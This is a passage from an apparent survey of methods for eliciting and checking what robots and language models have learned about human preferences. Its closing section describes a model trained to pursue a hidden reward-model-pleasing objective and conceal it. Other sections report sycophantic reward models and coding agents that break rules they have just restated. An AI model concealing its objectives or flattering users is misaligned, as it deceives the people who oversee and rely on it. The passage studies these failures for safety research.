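With simulated users, CLIPR chose the preferred action more often than GATE in all three sets of tasks: 83% against 64% for ambiguous kitchen requests, 48% against 34% for tidying a house, and 67% against 60% for fetching objects. Hyk and Saisubramanian then tested both with 30 people. In situations similar to the examples, CLIPR was right 84% of the time and GATE 70%. In less familiar situations, the difference between CLIPR (87%) and GATE (85%) was not significant. The researchers used a fixed preference profile with every method, so the study measures how well each method recovers known preferences.

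If CLIPR's accuracy drops unusually far below its past average, it may ask the user another question and propose new rules. It adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old rules on the decisions it made under the old ones. This resembles replaying the laptop scene after every update. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, the check rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions.

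The check has two gaps. CLIPR starts a new list of decisions whenever it adopts new rules, so a later revision could bring back a mistake that an earlier one had fixed. It also counts every decision equally, so a revision that gets two drinks right but sends one cup of coffee over the laptop would pass.

### Correcting a coding agent

In *TellOnce* (2026), Zhou, Guo and colleagues tested whether correcting a coding agent in one task changes its behaviour in the next. They collected 142 corrections from two months of one user's conversations and set aside 19 tasks, with 29 checks on the agent's behaviour, such as whether it had deleted its debugging files. They then varied the information six models had about the user's preferences.

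| What the agent had to work with | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All the user's rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit criteria, checked during the task | 70.1% |

An agent broke the relevant rule almost half the time, even when the rule was in its instructions. Some agents repeated the rule in their plans and then broke it. A robot that plans with a reward function doesn't have this problem, since the right weights lead directly to the right route. Corrections to a language agent therefore work only if the agent also acts on what it has learned.

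Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce, which turns a user's correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions, supported by the user's own words. If she rules out new dependencies for the whole project, it stores a rule for that project, but if she rules them out only for the present task, it stores nothing. Later corrections can revise the rule. Where possible, TellOnce also writes a check and tries it on invented examples before using it. During later tasks, a failed check can block an action or send a reply back for revision.

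In the main experiment, three simulated users corrected the agents during learning tasks. The agents then did new tasks with their memories frozen and no further corrections. On ClawArena, a benchmark in which the workspace changes as the agent works, GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one preference in 39% of its answers with TellOnce, 82% with the best competing memory system and 100% with no memory. In travel planning, the figures were 13%, 16% and 56%. Scores on the tasks themselves changed little.

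Much of the gain on ClawArena came from the checks. When the same model had the same relevant rules only as text, its violation rate was 56%. In a separate test, the share of applicable rules that TellOnce found fell from 93% to 80% as its library grew from 47 to 497 rules. TellOnce can therefore become more likely to miss a correction simply because the user has made many others.

Zhou and colleagues compared the simulated users with five AI researchers' real conversations, at 357 moments when the researcher had corrected the agent and 433 when they hadn't. The simulation was good at deciding when to object, with an F1 score of 0.906 (F1 combines missed corrections and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But it recovered the preference behind the real correction in only 66.8% of cases. The test was also easier than ordinary use would be, because almost half the sampled moments were corrections.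 If only one in twenty were, the same error rates would make more than half of the simulation's objections false alarms.

The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones, because each had a list of preferences and made a final check for violations it had missed. The experiment therefore shows what happens to a correction once someone has made it, but gives little evidence about whether a busy programmer would notice the problem. One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, wrote the rules, ran most of the checks and scored the results. If it misread a preference the same way each time, an agent could pass both the check and the evaluation while doing something the user didn't want.

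### What reward models learn from comparing texts

The reward models that developers train on comparisons between chatbot answers have no list of features, so they can learn to reward anything that tends to accompany the preferred answer, much as a robot may learn to avoid the cup that always stands next to the laptop. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them among the best available, for such errors. They also tried a simple repair. If $h$ is the model's internal representation of an answer, they compute

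$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

and score the answer from $h_{\text{new}}$. To find the direction $p$ for length, for example, they subtract the average representation of short correct answers from that of long ones and scale the result to length 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the repair removes everything in the representation that lies along $p$.

| Bias | Test | Result | Did the repair help? |
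|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Correct maths answers of about 170 or 480 words, each against a wrong answer | The oldest model favoured long answers; several newer ones penalized them | Yes |
| Overconfidence | Correct answers with an expression of doubt added | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average | Yes |
| Answer order | The correct option in different positions | Position affected every model, by 2% to 28% | Yes, for three models |
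| Sycophancy | A user who suggests a wrong answer | The models sided with the user 24% to 63% of the time | Not without a cost |
| Style | Answers more or less typical of a particular language model | Weak correlations with reward, about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 | No |

Correcting the training data for a bias can create the opposite bias, as the result for length shows. Developers of the newer models selected their data to remove the preference for long answers, and some of these models now prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A test for only the old bias would not have detected this.

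Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion, so a lack of knowledge didn't explain its agreement with users who were wrong. Their repair reduced that agreement, but it also caused problems such as less agreement with users who were right. The model's representation of agreeing with the user overlaps with its representation of being correct, which would make sense if users in the training data were usually right. More data of the same kind wouldn't separate the two, but comparisons in which the user is confidently wrong might.

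A bias that shows up clearly in a test can still do little harm. When Fein and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each maths question, removing the length bias raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The bias could do more harm when a language model trains against the reward for a long time and can write answers that exploit it, but the study didn't include such training.

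### Reaching what the person hadn't thought of

Unlike the robots in earlier sections, a language model has been trained on text about many kitchens, so it can ask about sleeping babies or nut allergies even though nobody coded them as features. Participants in the GATE study reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated, yet their later judgements followed much the same pattern as those of people who had written a paragraph without being asked any questions. This suggests that the conversations mostly helped people express standards they would have applied anyway once they saw a case, as the participant did with the .edu address. Helping people express their standards is valuable, but it is different from discovering a danger that neither the conversation nor the test cases mention.

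Most of the later experiments can't show such a discovery, because their simulated users have fixed preferences. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) finds that language models can generally uncover preferences the user hasn't volunteered, though their success varies widely between tasks. But a preference that a simulated user holds and hasn't mentioned is easier to elicit than one that a real person has never formed. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), the simulated user answers questions about listed preferences and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. The paper says this isn't meant to imitate real people.

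Training on such users may even discourage the most useful questions. The agent that Sun and colleagues trained lost reward when it asked about anything the hidden request didn't cover. The penalty makes the agent less annoying, but it would apply equally to a pointless question and to one about a hazard the user had forgotten. CLIPR has a related limit, since it asks about an attribute only if the example actions differ in it. If none of the examples involves a laptop, it won't ask about one.

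*Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct preferences as well as elicit the ones they have. Testing this would require a different kind of experiment, with real people and a way to find out later what the conversation missed. *Is That Clear?* (2026) uses part of this design. Its assistant asks about only two of the three decisions in each scenario, so the researchers can compare violations of preferences it asked about with violations of those it didn't. However, the researchers chose the questions, so the study doesn't test whether a model would have thought to ask them.

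A model that bases its questions on what people commonly mention will probably cover common hazards well, but it is less likely to ask about something specific to one home, such as a laptop that the owner always leaves under the newspaper.

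## Checking a specification after it has been elicited

A laptop that its owner always leaves under the newspaper may never come up while she teaches her robot, so she needs a way to check what the robot learned. Checking is easier than learning because it needs only a yes or no. In the first kitchen, for example, she can ask which of the two routes the robot prefers without knowing its exact closeness penalty.

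The check shouldn't reuse the questions used to train the robot. The robot fits its reward function to the overseer's answers, so it will usually reproduce them whether or not it has learned what she meant. If her true penalty is 10, robots with penalties of 5 and 50 will both choose the long route in the first kitchen, as she would, and their errors will show up only in other kitchens.

Asking new questions doesn't make a check fully independent of the elicitation. If the overseer watches the new trials through the same low camera she used during elicitation, she will approve the same mistakes again. The value of a check therefore depends on which errors it shares with the elicitation.

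### What random testing can show

The most obvious check is to let the robot work in randomly chosen situations and count its failures. Suppose it has none in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.01. The overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but she has learned little about rarer failures.

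| True failure rate | Chance that 300 trials include a failure | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 30,000 |

A robot that carries hot coffee over a sleeping baby in one home out of a thousand would have about a three in four chance of passing all 300 trials.

These figures assume that the trials resemble the situations the robot will meet and that the judge recognises every failure. If she notices only half the failures, 300 apparently clean trials put an upper bound of about 2% on the true failure rate. If she never notices a certain kind of failure, more trials won't reveal it.

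Random testing is useful because it checks behaviour rather than the reward function, so it can catch a frequent failure whatever the cause, including a missing feature or a bad planner. It misses failures that the person judging the trials doesn't recognise, or that the simulator, if one is used, doesn't reproduce. Searching for the scenes most likely to go wrong, as He and Dragan's robot did during design, can find rare failures sooner. But those scenes aren't a random sample, so finding no failures in them doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use.

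### A short test from many inequalities

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for something more like a driving test, a short list of questions that would work for any robot. They count a policy $\pi'$ as aligned to within $\varepsilon$ if

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi'}(s) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every state } s$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most intended reward the robot could expect to collect from state $s$, and $V^{\pi'}(s)$ is what it would collect by following its own policy. In other words, its regret must be small wherever it starts.

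In the simplest version, the overseer knows her reward function, the robot uses the same features as she does, and it plans perfectly for its own weights $w'$. For every state $s$, every best action $a$ and every worse action $b$, the robot's weights should satisfy

$$w'\cdot[\Phi(s,a)-\Phi(s,b)] > 0$$

Here $\Phi(s,a)$ is the expected total of each feature if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaves as the overseer wants. Brown and colleagues prove that if all these inequalities hold, every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward function is also optimal under the overseer's. The inequalities must be strict because otherwise a reward function that is zero everywhere would pass, even though every policy is optimal under it.

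The kitchen with three routes, plus the aimless detour, illustrates the test. The overseer's closeness penalty is 10, so she wants the long route. Let $t$ be the robot's penalty per unit of time and $p$ its closeness penalty.

| The long route must beat | Condition on the robot's weights |
|---|---|
| The short route (time 10, closeness 1) | $p > 4t$ |
| The middle route (time 11, closeness 0.5) | $p > 6t$ |
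| The aimless detour (time 19, closeness 0) | $t > 0$ |

The first condition is redundant, because any robot that satisfies the other two also satisfies it. In larger problems, a computer can find redundant conditions by linear programming. It leaves out one inequality and searches for weights that satisfy all the others but violate that one. If no such weights exist, the inequality is redundant.

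This leaves two questions to ask: whether the robot prefers the long route to the middle one, and whether it prefers the long route to the detour. A robot with penalties of 1 for time and 5 for closeness fails the first. A robot that is rewarded for delay fails the second. One with a closeness penalty of 50 passes both, correctly, because it takes the right route in this kitchen. Brown and colleagues also needed only two comparisons in a small island world. The first checked that a robot would rather reach the goal than wander on land, and the second that it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

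If the overseer can tolerate some regret, the test should leave out questions about differences too small to matter. With a tolerance of 3, she can drop the comparison between the long and middle routes, which differ by only 2. But if she has already removed the comparison with the short route as redundant, dropping this one too leaves only the detour question, and a robot that doesn't care about the laptop at all would pass. Brown and colleagues avoid this by filtering out small differences before looking for redundant questions.

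The number of questions a tester needs also depends on how the robot can answer. If it can report its weights, one question is enough. If the tester can only watch it act, no finite number of observations proves that it is exactly aligned, because a robot that acts at random might happen to do the right thing every time. Brown and colleagues tried three rules of thumb for choosing which states to watch, and all three sometimes passed a misaligned robot. The rule that picked the states where a mistake would matter most also asked many redundant questions, and it asked more of them on larger grids even when the reward function was no more complicated.

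### Two environments for every possible world

A robot that passes a test in one kitchen may still fail in another. Brown and colleagues prove that if the tester can build any environment, two are enough to check a robot for all environments with the same states and reward function, even if actions have different effects across those environments.

The proof uses gambles, with the reward rescaled so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. Suppose a spill is the worst state, coffee on the table is the best, and a mug waiting on the counter is worth 0.6. In the first environment, the robot can leave the mug on the counter or accept a gamble with a 55% chance of the table and a 45% chance of a spill. The gamble is worth only 0.55, so the robot should leave the mug. In the second environment, the chance of the table is 65%, so it should gamble. A robot that chooses correctly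 both times must value the mug on the counter between 0.55 and 0.65. Each environment offers a suitable gamble in every state except the best and the worst, so the two together bound all the other values in the same way.

To limit regret to a tolerance $\varepsilon$ with a discount factor $\gamma$, the margin on each side has to be $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the margin of 0.05 limits the regret to 1, out of a highest possible total of 10. The test is stricter than necessary. A robot that values the counter at 0.66 fails the second part, but it never loses more than 0.6 if its other values are right.

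The number of queries is constant, but each query asks for the robot's complete policy, so a world with 1,000 states requires 998 choices per environment. The tester also has to create a gamble between the best and worst outcomes in every state, which is hardly possible outside a simulator, and the robot must again plan perfectly. Above all, she has to know the correct value of every state in advance. Checking a reward function takes two environments, whereas learning one takes more as the required precision increases, but the checker has to start with the information that the learner is trying to find.

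### When the overseer can't write the answers down

Most overseers can't supply that information. For them, Brown and colleagues first elicit preferences through comparisons, then turn the answers into a test by removing duplicates, small differences and redundant questions. Every test question therefore comes from the elicitation, which makes the test reasonable for checking a different robot but poor for checking the one that learned from those answers.

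In a driving simulation with a simulated overseer, the best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them needed only 6 of 100 elicited questions. However, correctness was judged by agreement with the true reward function on more than 1,000 elicitation questions, not by regret in driving. In a pilot study, the researchers answered the questions themselves, and accuracy peaked at 72%. They labelled a reward function as aligned if one drive optimised for it looked reasonable, but they call this procedure unjustified because it ignores situations that a sensible driver would rarely reach.

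A reproduction study, *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, rebuilt the method from scratch and tested it in grid worlds with extra actions and with rewards that were not simple weighted sums. It found high accuracy and few errors of either kind. This is good evidence that the algorithms work as described, but it doesn't show how well they work with human answers.

Value alignment verification can find wrong weights with very few questions. Whether it finds a missing feature depends on who writes the test. A robot that measures only time prefers the middle route to the long one, so it fails a test written by someone who has thought of the laptop. If software with the same list of features as the robot writes the test, no question will depend on the laptop. Misjudgements also carry over into the test, so a robot with the correct penalty would fail one built from the answers that the low camera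 distorted.

A separate weakness is that the test assumes perfect planning. It checks a robot's preferences, but not whether the robot can or will act on them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues found that coding agents sometimes repeated a user's rule in their plans and then broke it.

### Asking for reasons

A robot can make the right choice for the wrong reason, and its behavior in familiar scenes may never reveal this. *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) proposes REVEALE, a method in which the robot explains its reward for a particular state, feature by feature, and a person approves or rejects the explanation.

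*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* gives the example of an automated car that has learned from drivers who always stop for people walking dogs. The data include no dogs on their own, so the car may have learned to stop for pedestrians with dogs, when it should stop for pedestrians or dogs. Both reward functions make it stop in every recorded scene. The paper then describes how the car might explain its reward for a scene with a person and dogs. The explanation attributes 0.5 to the combination, 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs and 0.1 to objects in general. From the low number for dogs, an overseer can tell that the car might not stop for a stray, without having to show it one.

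If the person rejects an explanation, the robot offers another from a different reward function that also fits the data, and she picks the better of the two. The robot then discards the reward functions that conflict with her choice. For weighted sums, Mahmud and colleagues show that $k$ choices between random pairs of explanations are enough to remove a share $x$ of the ambiguity if

$$k = \log_2\frac{1}{1-x}$$

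so 7 choices are enough to remove 99% of it. They tested REVEALE in five small domains where the data contained accidental correlations. It predicted preferences in new situations better than methods that learned from ranked trajectories alone, and in most domains its policies avoided more of the risky areas.

An explanation can expose one error that comparisons in the same scene can't. If a robot has learned to avoid the cup that stood beside the laptop instead of the laptop itself, its explanation would be "cup $-10$, laptop 0", which makes the error plain. But a saliency map, one of the three types of explanation Mahmud and colleagues tested, shows only the size of a feature's effect, so it would give the same number for a robot that avoids laptops and one that seeks them out.

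The method relies on a critic who can judge such numbers. She must realise that 0.15 is too low, though she doesn't have to foresee the stray dog. Many people find weights hard to state, so they may also find them hard to review. They will probably recognise that the laptop should matter more than the cup, but be much less sure whether the laptop's penalty should be 5 or 10. An explanation that uses only the robot's existing features can't include a missing one, although a critic might notice that it is absent. Once the robot learns from a rejected explanation, the critic's review becomes part of the elicitation and is no longer an independent check.

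Large reward models have no readable list of feature weights, so an explanation of one of their scores may be plausible but false. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests explanations by editing the answers that were scored. A language model generates a possible reason why a reward model scored one answer above another, for instance that it sounded more confident. The method then strengthens that quality in the lower-scoring answer and weakens it in the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher one falls, the explanation probably describes something that affects the reward model's scores. A person still has to decide whether that quality should affect them.

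### How far two rankings agree

The reward distances described earlier need the true reward function, which an overseer can't supply. She can, however, rank a few trajectories. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how closely her ranking agrees with that of a reward function:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward function and her ranking put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are the numbers of pairs tied only under the reward function and only in her ranking, respectively. The result ranges from $-1$ for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Multiplying the reward function by a positive constant doesn't change the result, and neither does potential-based shaping if the trajectories she compares have the same starting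 conditions.

The driving reward from the opening section ranked a safe trip first, then reckless driving, staying parked and a crash. A person would swap the middle two. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water task, for which many experts had written faulty reward functions. All of the practitioners could see how a "domain expert" had ranked 12 trajectories. They picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. They also reported a lower workload with the coefficient. The differences in time taken were not statistically significant, and the times did not include ranking the trajectories.

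The expert's ranking in this study came from the task's own score, so it was correct by construction. The result shows that practitioners can use a correct ranking much better when software summarises the disagreements for them, but the study didn't test whether a real expert would rank the trajectories correctly.

The coefficient counts every pair equally, so it is only a rough guide to regret. In the kitchen with four routes and a true penalty of 10, a robot with a penalty of 7 wrongly prefers the short route to the aimless detour but gets the other five pairs right. Its coefficient is 0.67, yet it takes the best route, so its regret is zero. The driving reward has the same coefficient but could put a reckless car on the road. An overseer therefore needs to see which pairs disagree. Two participants in the study liked the coefficient without the plot least of all the conditions, and the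 common complaint was that the number alone gave them too little information.

This check can find wrong weights and missing features if the trajectories differ in the relevant way. If no trajectory passes near a laptop, a perfect score is no evidence that the reward function treats laptops correctly. Muslimani and colleagues suggest sampling from agents partly trained on different reward functions to get varied behaviour. Scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200 in their task, but the task was a grid of 16 squares. Any mistake in the overseer's ranking also affects the coefficient. And if a designer adjusts the reward function until the coefficient reaches 1, the ranking is no longer an independent test and she needs a new one.

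### Deciding when teaching may stop

So far the overseer has carried out the check after teaching. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the robot judge for itself when it has seen enough demonstrations. It should stop once

$$P(\text{regret} \le \varepsilon \mid \text{demonstrations}) \ge 0.95$$

The researchers measure regret here as a share of the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random.

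The robot can't compute its true regret, but it can sample many reward functions from its current belief, calculate how much its policy would lose under each, and sort the losses. It then finds the loss that only the worst 5% exceed, called the 95% *value at risk*, and uses a slightly higher figure to allow for sampling error.

In the worked example from the opening section, the overseer's first choice of the long route left a 0.11 probability that her penalty was 2. Under that penalty, the long route loses 2 compared with the short one, which is twice the gap between the best route and a random choice. Since 0.11 is more than 5%, the robot has to continue. A second identical answer lowers this probability to about 0.01, so the value at risk falls to zero and the robot can stop.

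Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones in four simulated environments, including a driving task and a moon landing. The first simpler rule was to stop when new demonstrations no longer changed the policy, which was often too early. The second was to stop when the policy matched a held-out set of demonstrations. It was about as accurate as the new rule but needed more demonstrations. The new rule was also far more practical than earlier theoretical bounds, which would have required more than a million demonstrations to guarantee a regret of at most 10% of the gap.

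Eleven people then taught a robot in two of the environments. With the new rule, they had to demonstrate actions in 22% to 25% of the states, compared with 45% to 69% under the other rules. They also rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. In simulation, the rule still worked well when a fifth of the demonstrated actions were suboptimal.

The stopping rule can detect when the teaching has left too much uncertainty about what to do, but no other kind of fault. It shares every assumption of the elicitation because it uses the robot's own belief. The robot that measured only time and became almost sure that its overseer likes delay may stop learning, because the aimless detour looks perfect under that hypothesis. A robot that has received a thousand answers distorted by the low camera may stop too. The rule also ignores the worst 5% of the robot's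 belief, so a 1% chance that some action is disastrous doesn't keep the robot from stopping.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) guarantees an upper limit on the number of comparisons needed to predict the person's preferences with a low error rate, provided that all her answers are true. This is weaker than a guarantee of low regret, as the earlier example of the 1,000 routes shows.

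### Looking for faults in written rules

Language model developers write down much of what they want in long documents called model specifications. These documents can have faults before any model learns from them. Two rules may contradict each other, or a rule may be too vague to settle a case.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such faults by drawing pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They then had language models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph that promises a company's board a 50% saving from cloud computing, with no caveats. Over 410,000 requests remained after filtering.

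Twelve models from four companies answered a large set of these. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the spread of the scores measured how much the models disagreed. If models trained on the same specification respond very differently, the specification may be unclear.

Researchers checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three language models as judges. An answer failed if at least two judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

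| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because when five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no acceptable answer. The researchers found such cases, including requests where helping seemed to break a safety rule and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions. They also found the opposite fault, where different answers all pass even though some are more helpful. When a user asked how to build a self-defence tool, some models simply refused and others suggested safer alternatives. The judges passed all the answers because nothing in the specification favoured the more helpful ones.

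The judges also often disagreed, with each pair reaching the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of the answers. When one model planned a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, one judge accepted the plan because it contained no false statements, while another found it inaccurate because of the omissions. The failure rate depends heavily on how the verdicts are combined. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

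Disagreement between models is a useful sign of contradictions and vague wording. It can't reveal a rule that is clear, consistent and wrong, because models that have learned the rule will all follow it. It also can't reveal cases where every model breaks the rules in the same way. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification they should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. The method also shares some blind spots with the models it tests, since language models wrote the requests and judged the answers.

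### Do benchmark scores predict later performance?

Developers usually check a reward model on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers for it to rank. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, correlated with worse results after training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. In most of the benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. About 70% of the prompts are requests from real users that had not appeared in earlier tests, and the researchers checked for overlap with twenty common evaluations, which is the same precaution as asking the robot new questions.

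They then compared the benchmark scores with how well the reward models performed in two later uses. In the first, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model chose one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. In the second, they trained a language model against each of 17 reward models. Very low scores were some indication of poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good results. Some top-scoring reward models did much worse when they were built on a different base model from the language model being trained, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

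Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for successful training but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of using that reward model directly. The difference between using a reward model to select answers and using it in training also fits what we know about optimisation. Choosing among 16 answers leaves few chances to pick one that the reward model badly overrates, while long training can produce answers unlike any in the benchmark.

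A benchmark can find broad weaknesses, such as a reward model's inability to recognise factual errors. It is less useful for finding errors that appear only under optimisation. It may also share mistakes with the reward models it ranks, since language models helped label the answers. In the section on factual accuracy, an answer counted as accurate or inaccurate when two language models agreed. A general benchmark also contains no information about what a particular overseer wants.

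### Searching for an objective that someone has hidden

A model could also pass every test its developers think of and still pursue something they don't want. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover such an objective. Researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even where users would not want it, and not to reveal this objective. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models supposedly like chocolate in recipes.

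Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. Their methods included searching the data, provoking unusual behaviour and examining the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it didn't find the objective.

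One team's failure is weak evidence that conversation alone can't expose a hidden objective. But the result does suggest that access to a model's training data and internal activity matters. Both are evidence about how the model came to behave as it does, so they can reveal an error that doesn't show in its answers. Examining them also has less in common with the original elicitation than asking the model more questions would.

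The exercise was easier than a real investigation in one important respect, because the objective came from documents that the researchers had written and put into the training data, where the teams could find them. If a model picks up an unwanted objective by accident, from thousands of slightly biased comparisons, there may be no document that describes it. The investigators would also have to recognise the objective as unwanted. Extra chocolate in a recipe is an obvious fault, but a mild preference for agreeing with the user might look like politeness.
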